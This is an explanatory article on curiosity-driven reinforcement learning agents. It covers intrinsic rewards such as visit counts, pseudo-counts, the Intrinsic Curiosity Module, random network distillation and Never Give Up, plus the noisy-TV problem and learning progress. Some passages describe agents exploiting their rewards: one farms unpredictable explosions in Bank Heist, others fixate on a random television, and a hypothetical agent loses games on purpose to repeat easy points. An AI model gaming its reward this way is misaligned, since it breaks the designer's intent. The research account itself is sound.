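# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents and how open-ended exploration shapes their behaviour

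## What is a curiosity-driven agent, and what is a behavioural trait?

A curiosity-driven agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that learns by trial and error from rewards it computes from its own experience. Most trial-and-error learners pursue a score set by a designer, such as points in a video game. A curiosity-driven agent earns rewards for things like encountering something surprising or entering a place it has rarely been, either in addition to a task score or with no task at all. Engineers use these rewards mainly to help agents learn tasks where success is rare. The rewards also shape how an agent behaves, and some of the resulting habits have little to do with any task.

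### A robot in a maze

Curiosity-driven agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which behaviour improves through trial and error. For example, a robot might search a maze for a single prize far from the entrance. At each time step, the robot observes its *state*, the cell it is in, and picks an *action* (up, down, left or right). Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Reaching the prize earns 10 points, and every other step earns none. Each run, called an *episode*, ends when the robot reaches the prize or after 250 steps without it, and the robot then starts again from the entrance. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) used a maze with these same rules to test learning algorithms.

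The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the total reward still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) a little below 1, the return from the start of an episode is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 10 collected on the 40th step adds about 6.8 to the return, and the same prize on the 200th step adds about 1.4. Discounting therefore favours short routes.

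Chance also affects how an agent behaves. Every training run starts from a *seed*, a number that fixes the run's random choices, including the starting weights of the neural network. Two robots of the same design but with different seeds may try different corridors first, learn from what they find there, and end up behaving differently.

### Why random moves seldom reach the prize

Until the robot first finds the prize, every return is zero, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) described this kind of random "dithering" as the field's most widely used exploration method, despite its well-understood shortcomings.

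If the shortest route through a maze takes 40 moves, a robot that picks evenly among four directions will make exactly those moves on average once in 4^40 attempts, a number with 25 digits. Routes with detours also reach the goal, which improves the odds by an amount that depends on the maze and the time limit. For a task with a single distant goal, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) estimates that ε-greedy needs experience on the order of A^H, where A is the number of actions and H is roughly the number of steps to the goal.

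Researchers often simplify the maze to a chain of N states, with two actions and a large reward at the far end. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says a randomly moving agent needs an expected 2^(N−2) steps to reach that reward, or about 268 million for 30 states. An episode in that chain lasts only N + 9 steps, so an agent can make only a few wrong moves and still reach the reward. On a similar chain, *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) compared ε-greedy with an agent that had a separate objective for exploring. The second agent's search time grew only in proportion to the chain's length.

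Rewarding the robot for progress towards the prize does not always help. A designer could reward it for reducing its straight-line distance to the prize, but in a maze that may lead it into a dead end. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. If the baby simply tries to get closer to the sweets, it ends up at the foot of the furniture with an arm in the air. It does better to forget the sweets and play for some months, until it can walk, push chairs and climb on them.

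Random exploration can work better than the chains suggest. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) tested a rule that picks a random action and then repeats it for a while. Averaged over the Atari video games that are hardest to explore, this did about as well as several purpose-built exploration methods, some of them curiosity rewards, and unlike them it did not lose significant performance on the other games. According to the paper, the rule should do badly where hitting an obstacle ends the episode at once, or where an action has a different effect in each state. The arithmetic is therefore strongest as an argument against picking a new random action at every step.

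### A reward from the agent's own experience

An *intrinsic reward* gives the robot something to learn from before it first reaches the prize. Suppose the robot earns one point whenever it enters a cell for the first time in its lifetime. It then receives rewards within a few steps, and it earns the most by heading for the edge of the territory it knows. The prize is still the *extrinsic reward*, which the designer sets for the task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines a reward as intrinsic when it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not from hidden properties of the environment. A bonus for nearing the prize would not qualify, since the designer has to know where the prize is.

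In most systems the agent receives the two together:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic reward

The weight affects whether the agent gains more from exploring or from reaching the prize. In a maze of 300 cells, a weight of 1 makes a full tour worth 300 points before discounting, compared with 10 for the prize. A weight of 0.01 cuts the tour to 3. Designers usually pick one fixed number and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Others shrink the weight during training because, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a bonus that never fades changes the problem the agent is solving and can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task.

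In the limiting case, the extrinsic reward is zero and curiosity alone drives the agent. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies this as reward-free exploration and distinguishes it from "blind" exploration, which also ignores extrinsic reward but uses no information about what the agent has seen or learned.

An agent can collect a lot of intrinsic reward without learning what it most needs to know. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play mode keeps the display flashing digits and colours by a random rule that the agent already knows. The paper proves that several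 standard intrinsic rewards, including one for hard-to-predict observations and one for influence over what comes next, are highest for agents that skip the inspection. The environment is contrived, and the proof concerns ideal maximisers rather than trained agents, but it shows that a high curiosity score does not prove good exploration.

### From monkeys and puzzles to machines

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In the first half of the twentieth century, Clark Hull's influential drive theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. The theory had trouble explaining exploration. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes experiments in which hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid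 to reach one, while monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. He called this "intrinsic motivation" and postulated a drive to manipulate things.

Robert White objected in 1959 that adding a new drive for each such finding would stretch the idea of a drive beyond recognition. He grouped exploration, manipulation and play under *competence*, meaning effective interaction with the environment. Daniel Berlyne asked instead what makes a thing interesting. He suggested qualities such as novelty, surprise and complexity, and thought that moderate amounts attract an animal most, since too much puts it off. Kidd and Hayden (2015) explain in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* that he also distinguished *specific* curiosity, about a particular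 piece of information, from *diversive* curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation like that felt in boredom.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into an algorithm in two papers from 1991. The first gave the agent a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, and rewarded the agent whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model improves, the reward for a familiar situation shrinks and the agent moves on, which Schmidhuber called getting "bored". In the second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explained that inherently random events would keep producing reward forever under this scheme, so he rewarded improvement in the reliability of the predictions instead. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than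 under random search, because the agent concentrated on the states where it could still learn.

In the mid-2000s, Singh, Barto and Chentanez applied White's side of the argument to machines in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated playroom held a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the bell rang in the dark with the music playing. The agent earned intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound, in proportion to how badly it had predicted them. It mastered the light first, and as the light became predictable and earned less reward, it moved on to harder events. Each time it mastered an event, it gained a *skill*, a behaviour it could reuse. The designers then offered an extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry, which takes 14 actions from scratch. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent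 with intrinsic reward learned much faster than one without it. The designers had helped it by deciding in advance that changes in light and sound would earn intrinsic reward.

Barto and Schmidhuber disagree about what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber holds that it serves to build a better predictive model of the world, and that control follows from that. Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it helps an agent to control things, so curiosity should build a broad stock of reusable skills. Barto also doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In an animal, the nervous system produces every reward signal, and both food and play contribute to survival, though play does so less directly and with less certainty. The line is easier to draw in practice for artificial agents, because someone wrote the reward function and can say which part refers to the task.

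### Behaviour, repertoire, trait and capability

A *behaviour* is something an agent does at one moment in one situation, such as the playroom agent flicking the light switch. An agent's *behavioural repertoire* is the set of distinct behaviours it can produce. By the end of training, the playroom agent's repertoire ranges from switching on the light to setting off the monkey.

A *behavioural trait* is a tendency that stays consistent over time and across situations and that differs between agents. If one maze robot keeps to the walls in every maze throughout its life, while a robot with a different random seed cuts through the open middle, each shows a trait. A *capability* is what an agent can do when a task requires it, regardless of what it usually does. Both robots may be equally capable of reaching any cell.

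These are easy to confuse. The playroom agent kept flicking the switch long after the light had stopped bringing much intrinsic reward, because turning on the light was a step towards the music and the monkey. A count of switch presses would suggest a lasting preference for light, although most of the presses served those other goals. Barto describes an older experiment in which rats learned, while hungry, to run down an alley for food. They ran more slowly as soon as the experimenter tested them well fed, but this didn't mean they had lost the ability to run.

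The same act can also come from different tendencies. Kidd and Hayden ask whether a child who picks a risky door over a safe one is curious or merely fond of risk, which cannot be determined from one choice. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues point out in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that curiosity in animals and people is a hidden state that researchers infer from exploratory behaviour. With an artificial agent, researchers can read the reward formula, which removes part of the problem. They still cannot tell from the formula which habits the agent will form, and these may differ between random seeds. Averaging over 100 runs, as in the playroom experiment, is a good way to show that intrinsic reward speeds up learning, but it would hide any habits that differed between runs. A claim about traits therefore needs repeated observation of individual agents.

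### What "open-ended" adds

Some exploration comes to an end. A robot has finished exploring its maze once it has entered all 300 cells, and the playroom agent runs out of new events once the monkey no longer surprises it. *Open-ended exploration* has no fixed task or end point, and new behaviours can keep appearing. A 1957 theory from psychology suggests how this might work. William Dember and Robert Earl proposed that animals prefer stimuli slightly more complex than those they are used to. With experience, an animal finds its preferred stimulus simpler, so it comes to prefer a slightly more complex one, and the process repeats.

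An intrinsic reward does not guarantee open-ended exploration. Belikov reviews the main families of intrinsic reward and finds that each has characteristic ways for exploration to stall or for behaviour to stop growing more complex. Open-ended exploration requires an environment with more to discover and a reward that keeps giving the agent an incentive to discover it.

### A reward that changes as the agent learns

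The prize in the maze is worth 10 points in every episode, but the robot gets the bonus for a new cell only once. Learning algorithms generally rely on rewards like the prize, where the same action in the same state gives the same reward on average. As Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) explain in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, the bonus breaks this assumption because it depends on the whole record of the robot's visits, while the robot observes only its current cell. A move that earned a bonus earlier can earn nothing now, and the robot can't observe why. Rewards based on a learned predictor have the same problem because the predictor keeps changing during training.

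The proposed remedy is to give the agent the record from which the bonus is computed, for instance by adding the visit counts to its observations. The reward then depends only on what the agent can observe. The policy has much more input to process, but the change improved exploration with several kinds of bonus, including in mazes and three-dimensional navigation. The bonus still changes as the agent learns, and so does the behaviour that earns the most.

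How a curious agent's behaviour changes during training depends on how its curiosity bonus is calculated. A robot rewarded for entering each cell of a maze for the first time pushes outward early in training. Once it has entered every cell, the bonus is always zero, and its movements depend on the task reward and the lasting effects of earlier training. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes a bonus that instead grows with the time since the agent last visited a state, which Richard Sutton built into an agent called Dyna-Q+ in 1990. A robot with that bonus has reason to patrol the maze indefinitely, because the reward for returning to a cell grows while the robot is away. In the first few episodes, an observer might see no difference between the two robots.

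## How does surprise become a reward?

Most curiosity rewards fade more gradually than a one-off bonus for each new cell of a maze, which treats a cell as fully known after a single look. These rewards compare what the agent observes with some record of its past, and the choice of record determines which places attract the agent and for how long.

### Counting visits

A count bonus gives the agent a reward of 1/√n on its n-th visit to a state. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the typical error in an average estimated from n measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore roughly follows how unsure the agent still is about what happens in that state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that most theoretical results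 on exploration depend on this quantity.

Some designers use a bonus of 1/n instead, which also starts at 1 but falls to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Over the first hundred visits to one state, the 1/√n bonuses add up to about 18.6 and the 1/n bonuses to about 5.2. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

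A count bonus rewards the agent for visiting a state based only on how rarely it has been there before. An empty dead end therefore gives the same bonus as a room full of machinery if the agent has visited both equally often.

### Counting screens that never repeat

Counting visits to each state works in a maze with 300 cells, but it fails on camera images and game screens, which almost never repeat exactly. If a single car in the background has moved, the screen counts as a new state and the agent gets the full bonus again.

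Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. It relies on a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has processed so far. The calculation takes the model's probability for the screen, ρ, then trains the model once on that screen and takes the new probability, ρ′. If the model were a plain tally, with N sightings of this screen among n screens, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

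pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose that early in training, seeing a screen once raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count N is then about 1.9, and the bonus, 1/√N, is 0.72. If one viewing much later in training raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The bonus is larger in the first case because a big jump in probability means the model had been trained on little relevant experience.

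To check whether pseudo-counts behave like real counts, the researchers used *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with the number of real crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, so they are better for comparing how familiar two screens are than for estimating how often the agent has seen either.

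The bonus made the most difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms in which points are rare. Most agents published before then scored close to zero and missed most of the 24 rooms on the first level. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to pass consistently through 15 of those rooms.

In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) built a neural density model for computing pseudo-counts and set out the conditions it must meet. Seeing a screen must never make that screen less probable, and the model must learn more slowly over time. If it kept learning at a constant rate, its probabilities would keep changing by large amounts, so the pseudo-count of a familiar screen would stop growing and its bonus would never fade.

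### Predicting the effects of an action

Counts don't reflect what the agent understands about a place. A reward for prediction error, like Schmidhuber's from 1991, does, but it quickly misleads the agent when applied directly to images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the tree. They wanted a reward that depends on what the agent controls and on what can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else, but not on the leaves.

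Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM) has three parts, all of them neural networks:

1. An encoder turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model takes the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A forward model takes the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features.

The reward comes from the forward model's mistake:

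intrinsic reward = (η/2) × squared distance between predicted and actual features

where η (eta) is a scaling factor.

The inverse model filters out the leaves. When the agent turns left, the walls slide to the right across its view, so their position helps to identify the action. The leaves move the same way whichever action the agent takes, so the encoder isn't trained to keep them in the features. The forward model therefore doesn't have to predict them, and they produce no reward. As *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out, the encoder in this design learns only from the inverse model's errors. If it also learned from the forward model's errors, the encoder could reduce those errors by giving every image the same features, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

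Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a single point for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. They then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels had managed the task without noise but did much worse with it. From a starting point 350 steps away, the pixel-predicting agent never succeeded. The module's agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method was run three times. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the agents found the vest.

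The filter is meant to keep what matters to the agent, but the encoder is trained only to keep what helps identify the agent's last action. A car driven by someone else may reveal little about that action, even when it matters a great deal to the agent.

The ICM rewards the agent when its actions have effects it cannot yet predict. This reward shrinks as the forward model improves, and it can run out while much of the world remains unseen. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with curiosity as its only reward on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more curiosity training on the third level, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become predictable. With almost no reward left to guide it, the policy slowly deteriorated,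 which the researchers compare to boredom.

### Copying a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced predicting the future with an arbitrary prediction problem. Its method, *random network distillation* (RND), uses two neural networks that see the same observation. The *target* network has fixed random weights, and the *predictor* network learns to reproduce the target's output. The squared difference between the two outputs is the agent's reward.

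Suppose the target turns a screen into the numbers 0.3 and −0.7. An untrained predictor that outputs 0 and 0 has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so the agent receives a reward of 0.58. After the agent has seen many similar screens, the predictor outputs 0.28 and −0.65. The reward for the same screen is then 0.02² + 0.05² = 0.0029, which is 200 times smaller.

This works because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training examples. The researchers demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of examples of another digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error was lower when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit, much as a count bonus falls with each visit.

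In principle, a very good predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and then even unseen places would produce no reward. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far. The fixed target also has an advantage over a forward model, because the same screen always has the same correct answer, even when events in the world are random. That removes one cause of the *noisy-TV problem*, in which unpredictable but meaningless events hold the agent's attention.

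RND therefore rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has already seen, whether or not its own actions produced them. The designer partly controls how quickly this bonus fades. When Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game in parallel instead of 32, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the experience. Otherwise the predictor would have learned faster, and the bonus for a new screen might have vanished before the policy had learned to reach it. They think these short-lived bonuses help the agent find other new states nearby.

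The inputs also need rescaling, because a frozen network cannot adapt to the brightness or range of a particular game, and its outputs barely vary if its inputs barely vary. The researchers subtract each input's running average, divide by its running standard deviation, and limit the result to between −5 and 5. They get the first estimates of the average and standard deviation by having an agent act randomly for a short while before training.

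### Keeping curiosity and score in proportion

Prediction errors can be large in one game and tiny in another, and they shrink as training goes on, so a curiosity weight that works in one setting can be useless elsewhere. RND addresses this with *reward normalisation*, which divides each intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. If these returns typically vary by 50 points in one game and by 0.5 in another, the division brings both to a spread of about 1. It also offsets some of the decline in the errors during training, because when they all shrink together, the divisor eventually shrinks too. The remaining differences between familiar and less familiar places therefore continue to influence the agent.

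Another difficulty is how far ahead the agent should look. Most learning algorithms maintain a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return from each state. RND keeps separate estimates for the game score and curiosity and adds them together, which works because the total return is the sum of the two returns. Separate estimates also let each reward have its own discount factor. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity, so points 500 steps away keep 61% of their value, while novelty at the same distance keeps less than 1%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising curiosity's discount factor as well made performance worse.

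The two estimates can also treat the end of a game differently. Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who tries a risky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her future curiosity reward dropped to zero at "game over", she would become too cautious, but losing only means she has to spend time replaying the familiar opening. RND's curiosity return therefore continues into the next game. The score return has to stop when the game ends, because otherwise an agent could collect easy points near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

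Separate estimates alone did not help. When both returns stopped at the end of a game, a single combined estimate did slightly better. Letting curiosity continue across games led the agents to more rooms, though their average scores were similar. Later work has still kept separate estimates. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for battles between teams of agents, includes RND and evaluates actions separately for each reward before adding the results. Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, used both separate estimates and normalisation in their experiments.

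### Never Give Up: two kinds of novelty

With RND or a lifetime count, a place that has lost its novelty gives the agent no reason to return, even if it is the only route to somewhere unexplored. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, tackled this by multiplying a novelty score that resets in every episode by one that lasts a lifetime:

intrinsic reward = episodic novelty × lifetime factor

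The agent starts each episode with an empty memory, which is used to compute the episodic score. At every step, an encoder trained with an inverse model, as in the ICM, turns the screen into features. The algorithm compares these with the most similar entries in the memory to estimate n, the number of times the agent has been somewhere similar during this episode, and sets the score to roughly 1/√n. It then multiplies this score by the lifetime factor, an RND error rescaled so that an average error gives 1 and each standard deviation above the average adds 1. The algorithm keeps the factor between 1 and 5. If the episodic score is 0.5, a screen with an average RND error gives a reward of 0.5, a screen two standard deviations above average gives 1.5, and the maximum is 2.5.

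The episodic score encourages the agent to visit as many different places as possible within an episode. The same places earn reward again in the next episode. The lifetime factor directs the agent towards places it has rarely seen throughout training. As those places become familiar, the factor settles at 1 and leaves the episodic score unchanged, so the combined reward never disappears.

The researchers examined the agent's behaviour in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step. The layout was new in each episode, there was no task reward, and touching a wall ended the episode. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often over a few dozen cells, to the next unexplored opening. When the researchers swapped the learned features for fixed random ones, or used plain RND, the agent learned to avoid the walls but did not search the maze.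 It could collect novelty by stepping back and forth between two cells, since the colours were different each time. The search therefore depended on the inverse model as well as the memory. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that because the inverse model compares consecutive observations, it may miss effects that take longer to appear.

For an agent with a single policy, adding the lifetime factor raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700. In *Pitfall!*, a jungle game with very sparse rewards, the average fell from 15,200 to 9,400, although there were only three runs and they varied widely. The researchers suggest that many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so entering a new one earns little novelty reward, while the changing on-screen timer makes familiar rooms seem new.

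A reward that never fades can also interfere with the task. In *Pong*, where the game score alone is enough to learn from, the single-policy agent scored −9.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player. The full version of Never Give Up scored 19.6. It trains 32 policies in one shared network, with curiosity weights from 0 to 0.3, and uses the policy with weight 0 when only the score matters.

Multiplication also gives the agent little reward for returning to a place it has just visited, even one it has rarely visited over its lifetime. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds novelty and surprise instead, so a high value on either is enough for a large reward. Its algorithm also uses the sum to choose which past experiences the agent learns from again.

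More elaborate curiosity rewards do not always work better. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system and judged each by how well the resulting world model supported later tasks. The Never Give Up reward did best in image-based tasks that build on simpler skills, but elsewhere simple curiosity rewards often matched or beat elaborate ones. The rewards in this system used the world model's internal features rather than raw images, and the researchers suggest that good features may already supply much of the structure that exploration needs.

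### Newer ways to keep exploration going

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change how the reward fades, or how well the agent adapts as it changes. Radji and Maillard reward *information gain*, the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty. They calculate it directly from a fixed set of random features, without training a predictor. In the simplest case, with a single feature that always equals 1 and their standard settings, the bonus after n recorded visits is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)). It starts at 0.35 and drops to 0.005 after 96 visits, close to the 1/n pattern that risks ending exploration too early. To slow the decline, they record only a random 6.25% of the agent's observations, so the 96 visits count as about six and the bonus is still 0.07. Over 32 runs per task, the method did about as well as RND and other established methods, and its formula is easier to analyse.

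Even a well-designed bonus is of little use if the policy stops adapting to it. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that as the frontier of exploration moves, a network gradually loses its ability to learn. More of its neurons become inactive, and the agent stops reaching new places. Their method, DEVOTE, regularly shifts the weights of its exploration networks slightly towards new random values. Like RND, it measures novelty by how well one network has learned to match a fixed random function. It trains another network to estimate how much novelty the agent can reach from each state over the longer term, so an ordinary corridor becomes attractive if it leads somewhere new. In tests without a task reward, DEVOTE explored more than RND in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and equalled the best competing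 method in a third environment. RND failed in the maze, where the frontier keeps moving and, according to the researchers' tests, refreshing the weights matters most.

*Temporal contrastive curiosity* (C-TeC) is a larger departure because it rewards states with unpredictable futures. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one encoder on the current state and action and another on later states. Training brings the two outputs closer when the later state followed in the same run and pushes them apart when it came from elsewhere. The reward is the distance between the outputs for the present and for a later state the agent reached, so it is large when the present gives little indication of what will follow.

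An example with four rooms shows how this reward differs from a count. Suppose the agent has spent equal time in each room and its encoders are perfect. The expected reward is highest where the range of possible futures matches the agent's overall experience. A junction that leads to each room with equal probability scores 0, the maximum. A corridor to two rooms scores −0.69, and a dead end that always leads to the same room scores −1.39. (The working version uses distances, which cannot be negative, but the order is the same.) If a room accounted for only 1% of past visits, a spot that always led there would score −4.6. In this idealised form, C-TeC gives more reward to familiar places with many possible futures than to places that are merely unfamiliar. Real encoders are imperfect, and their errors add reward in places they have not yet learned to represent.

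The algorithm compares possible futures against a record of the agent's past visits. As the agent moves, that record changes, and so do the most rewarding places. In a simplified mathematical analysis, Mohamed and colleagues found no easily reached point at which this process would settle. They suggest that this lasting reward may explain why C-TeC visited more distinct states than RND and the ICM in two simulated mazes and a robot arm task. Random noise does not help the encoders match each future to its present, so training does little to make them represent it.

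ETD, a method published by Yuhua Jiang and colleagues in 2025, instead rewards the agent for reaching states that are far in time from everything it has seen in the current episode. To do this, it learns roughly how many steps separate two states. When Mohamed and colleagues compared ETD with C-TeC without a task reward, the two performed similarly in an ant-robot maze. ETD did better with the robot arm, and C-TeC did better with a humanoid robot, although its results there varied more. C-TeC also had a clear lead in *Crafter*, a survival game in which gathering materials makes new tools possible. The researchers tentatively suggest that, in such a game, rewarding the agent for what a state can lead to works better than rewarding it for the state's distance from the past.

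## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and what prevents it?

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward from random events without learning anything. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, named after the example of a curious agent that keeps watching random static on a television.

### Error that more data cannot remove

Suppose an agent can visit two rooms. In one, a coin lands heads (1) or tails (0) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever. In the other room, a maze, the error starts at 0.9 and falls by a third with each visit, to 0.6, 0.4, 0.27 and 0.18, before levelling off at about 0.1. After four visits, the error is lower in the maze than in the coin room, so an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from watching the coin and leaves the maze before it has finished learning.

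An agent can instead be rewarded for *learning progress*, the fall in its prediction error. It earns 0.3, 0.2, 0.13 and 0.09 on its first four visits to the maze, but nothing in the coin room, because the error there stays the same. The agent therefore has a reason to stay in the maze until the error stops falling.

Statisticians call uncertainty that more data would remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty that no amount of data can remove *aleatoric*. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal statistical learner the two simply add up:

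expected surprise = information gain + noise

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the environment works, and noise is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew all the rules. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first flip produces one bit of surprise, all of it information gain, and later flips produce none. A coin that the agent knows is fair produces one bit of surprise on every flip, all of it noise. A reward for surprise is therefore the same for both coins on the first flip.

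Noise misleads curious agents most when some places have more of it than others. If every room contained a fair coin, the coins would add 0.25 to the error everywhere, and the agent would still get the most reward where it had the most to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a simple curve-fitting example. The model's total uncertainty is highest where data are missing if the noise is the same everywhere, but if the noise varies, total uncertainty also peaks in a noisy region where the model already has plenty of data.

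### The television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching it. Agents with no curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

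The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents using features from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), and for those using features from a fixed random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in the end.

In the original ICM test, the inverse model filtered out white noise because the noise carried no information about the agent's last action. With the remote control, a new picture on the screen shows that the agent has just pressed the button, so training favours an encoder that keeps features of the picture. The forward model can't predict those features because the next channel is random. Inverse-dynamics features therefore offer little protection against noise that the agent itself triggers.

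Random network distillation (RND) does not predict the effects of actions, but it can also get stuck on noise. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Both RND and inverse-dynamics agents did much worse when this action was available. The researchers suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a noise source produces many new images, because each one still looks novel.

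The Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a trap that nobody put there on purpose. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity as its only reward learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new locations. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's game score rose even as it covered much less of the maze, which made the score a misleading measure of exploration.

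### Measuring learning progress

The simplest version of learning progress compares the model's error on an event before and after training on it:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner later used learning progress in a robot study called the Playground Experiment. The formula above can still reward noise, because training on a random outcome reduces the model's error on that same outcome. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error on that flip drops from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the agent earns a reward of about 0.05. If the coin then lands tails, the prediction moves back to 0.495 and the agent earns another reward, even though the model is no better at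 predicting the next flip.

Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each observation for how much it improves the model's predictions of everything that follows in the episode, compared with predictions made without it. Retraining a model for every comparison would take a lot of computation, so they use a sequence model that adjusts its predictions to the observations in its input without changing its weights. They can then make each comparison by masking one observation.

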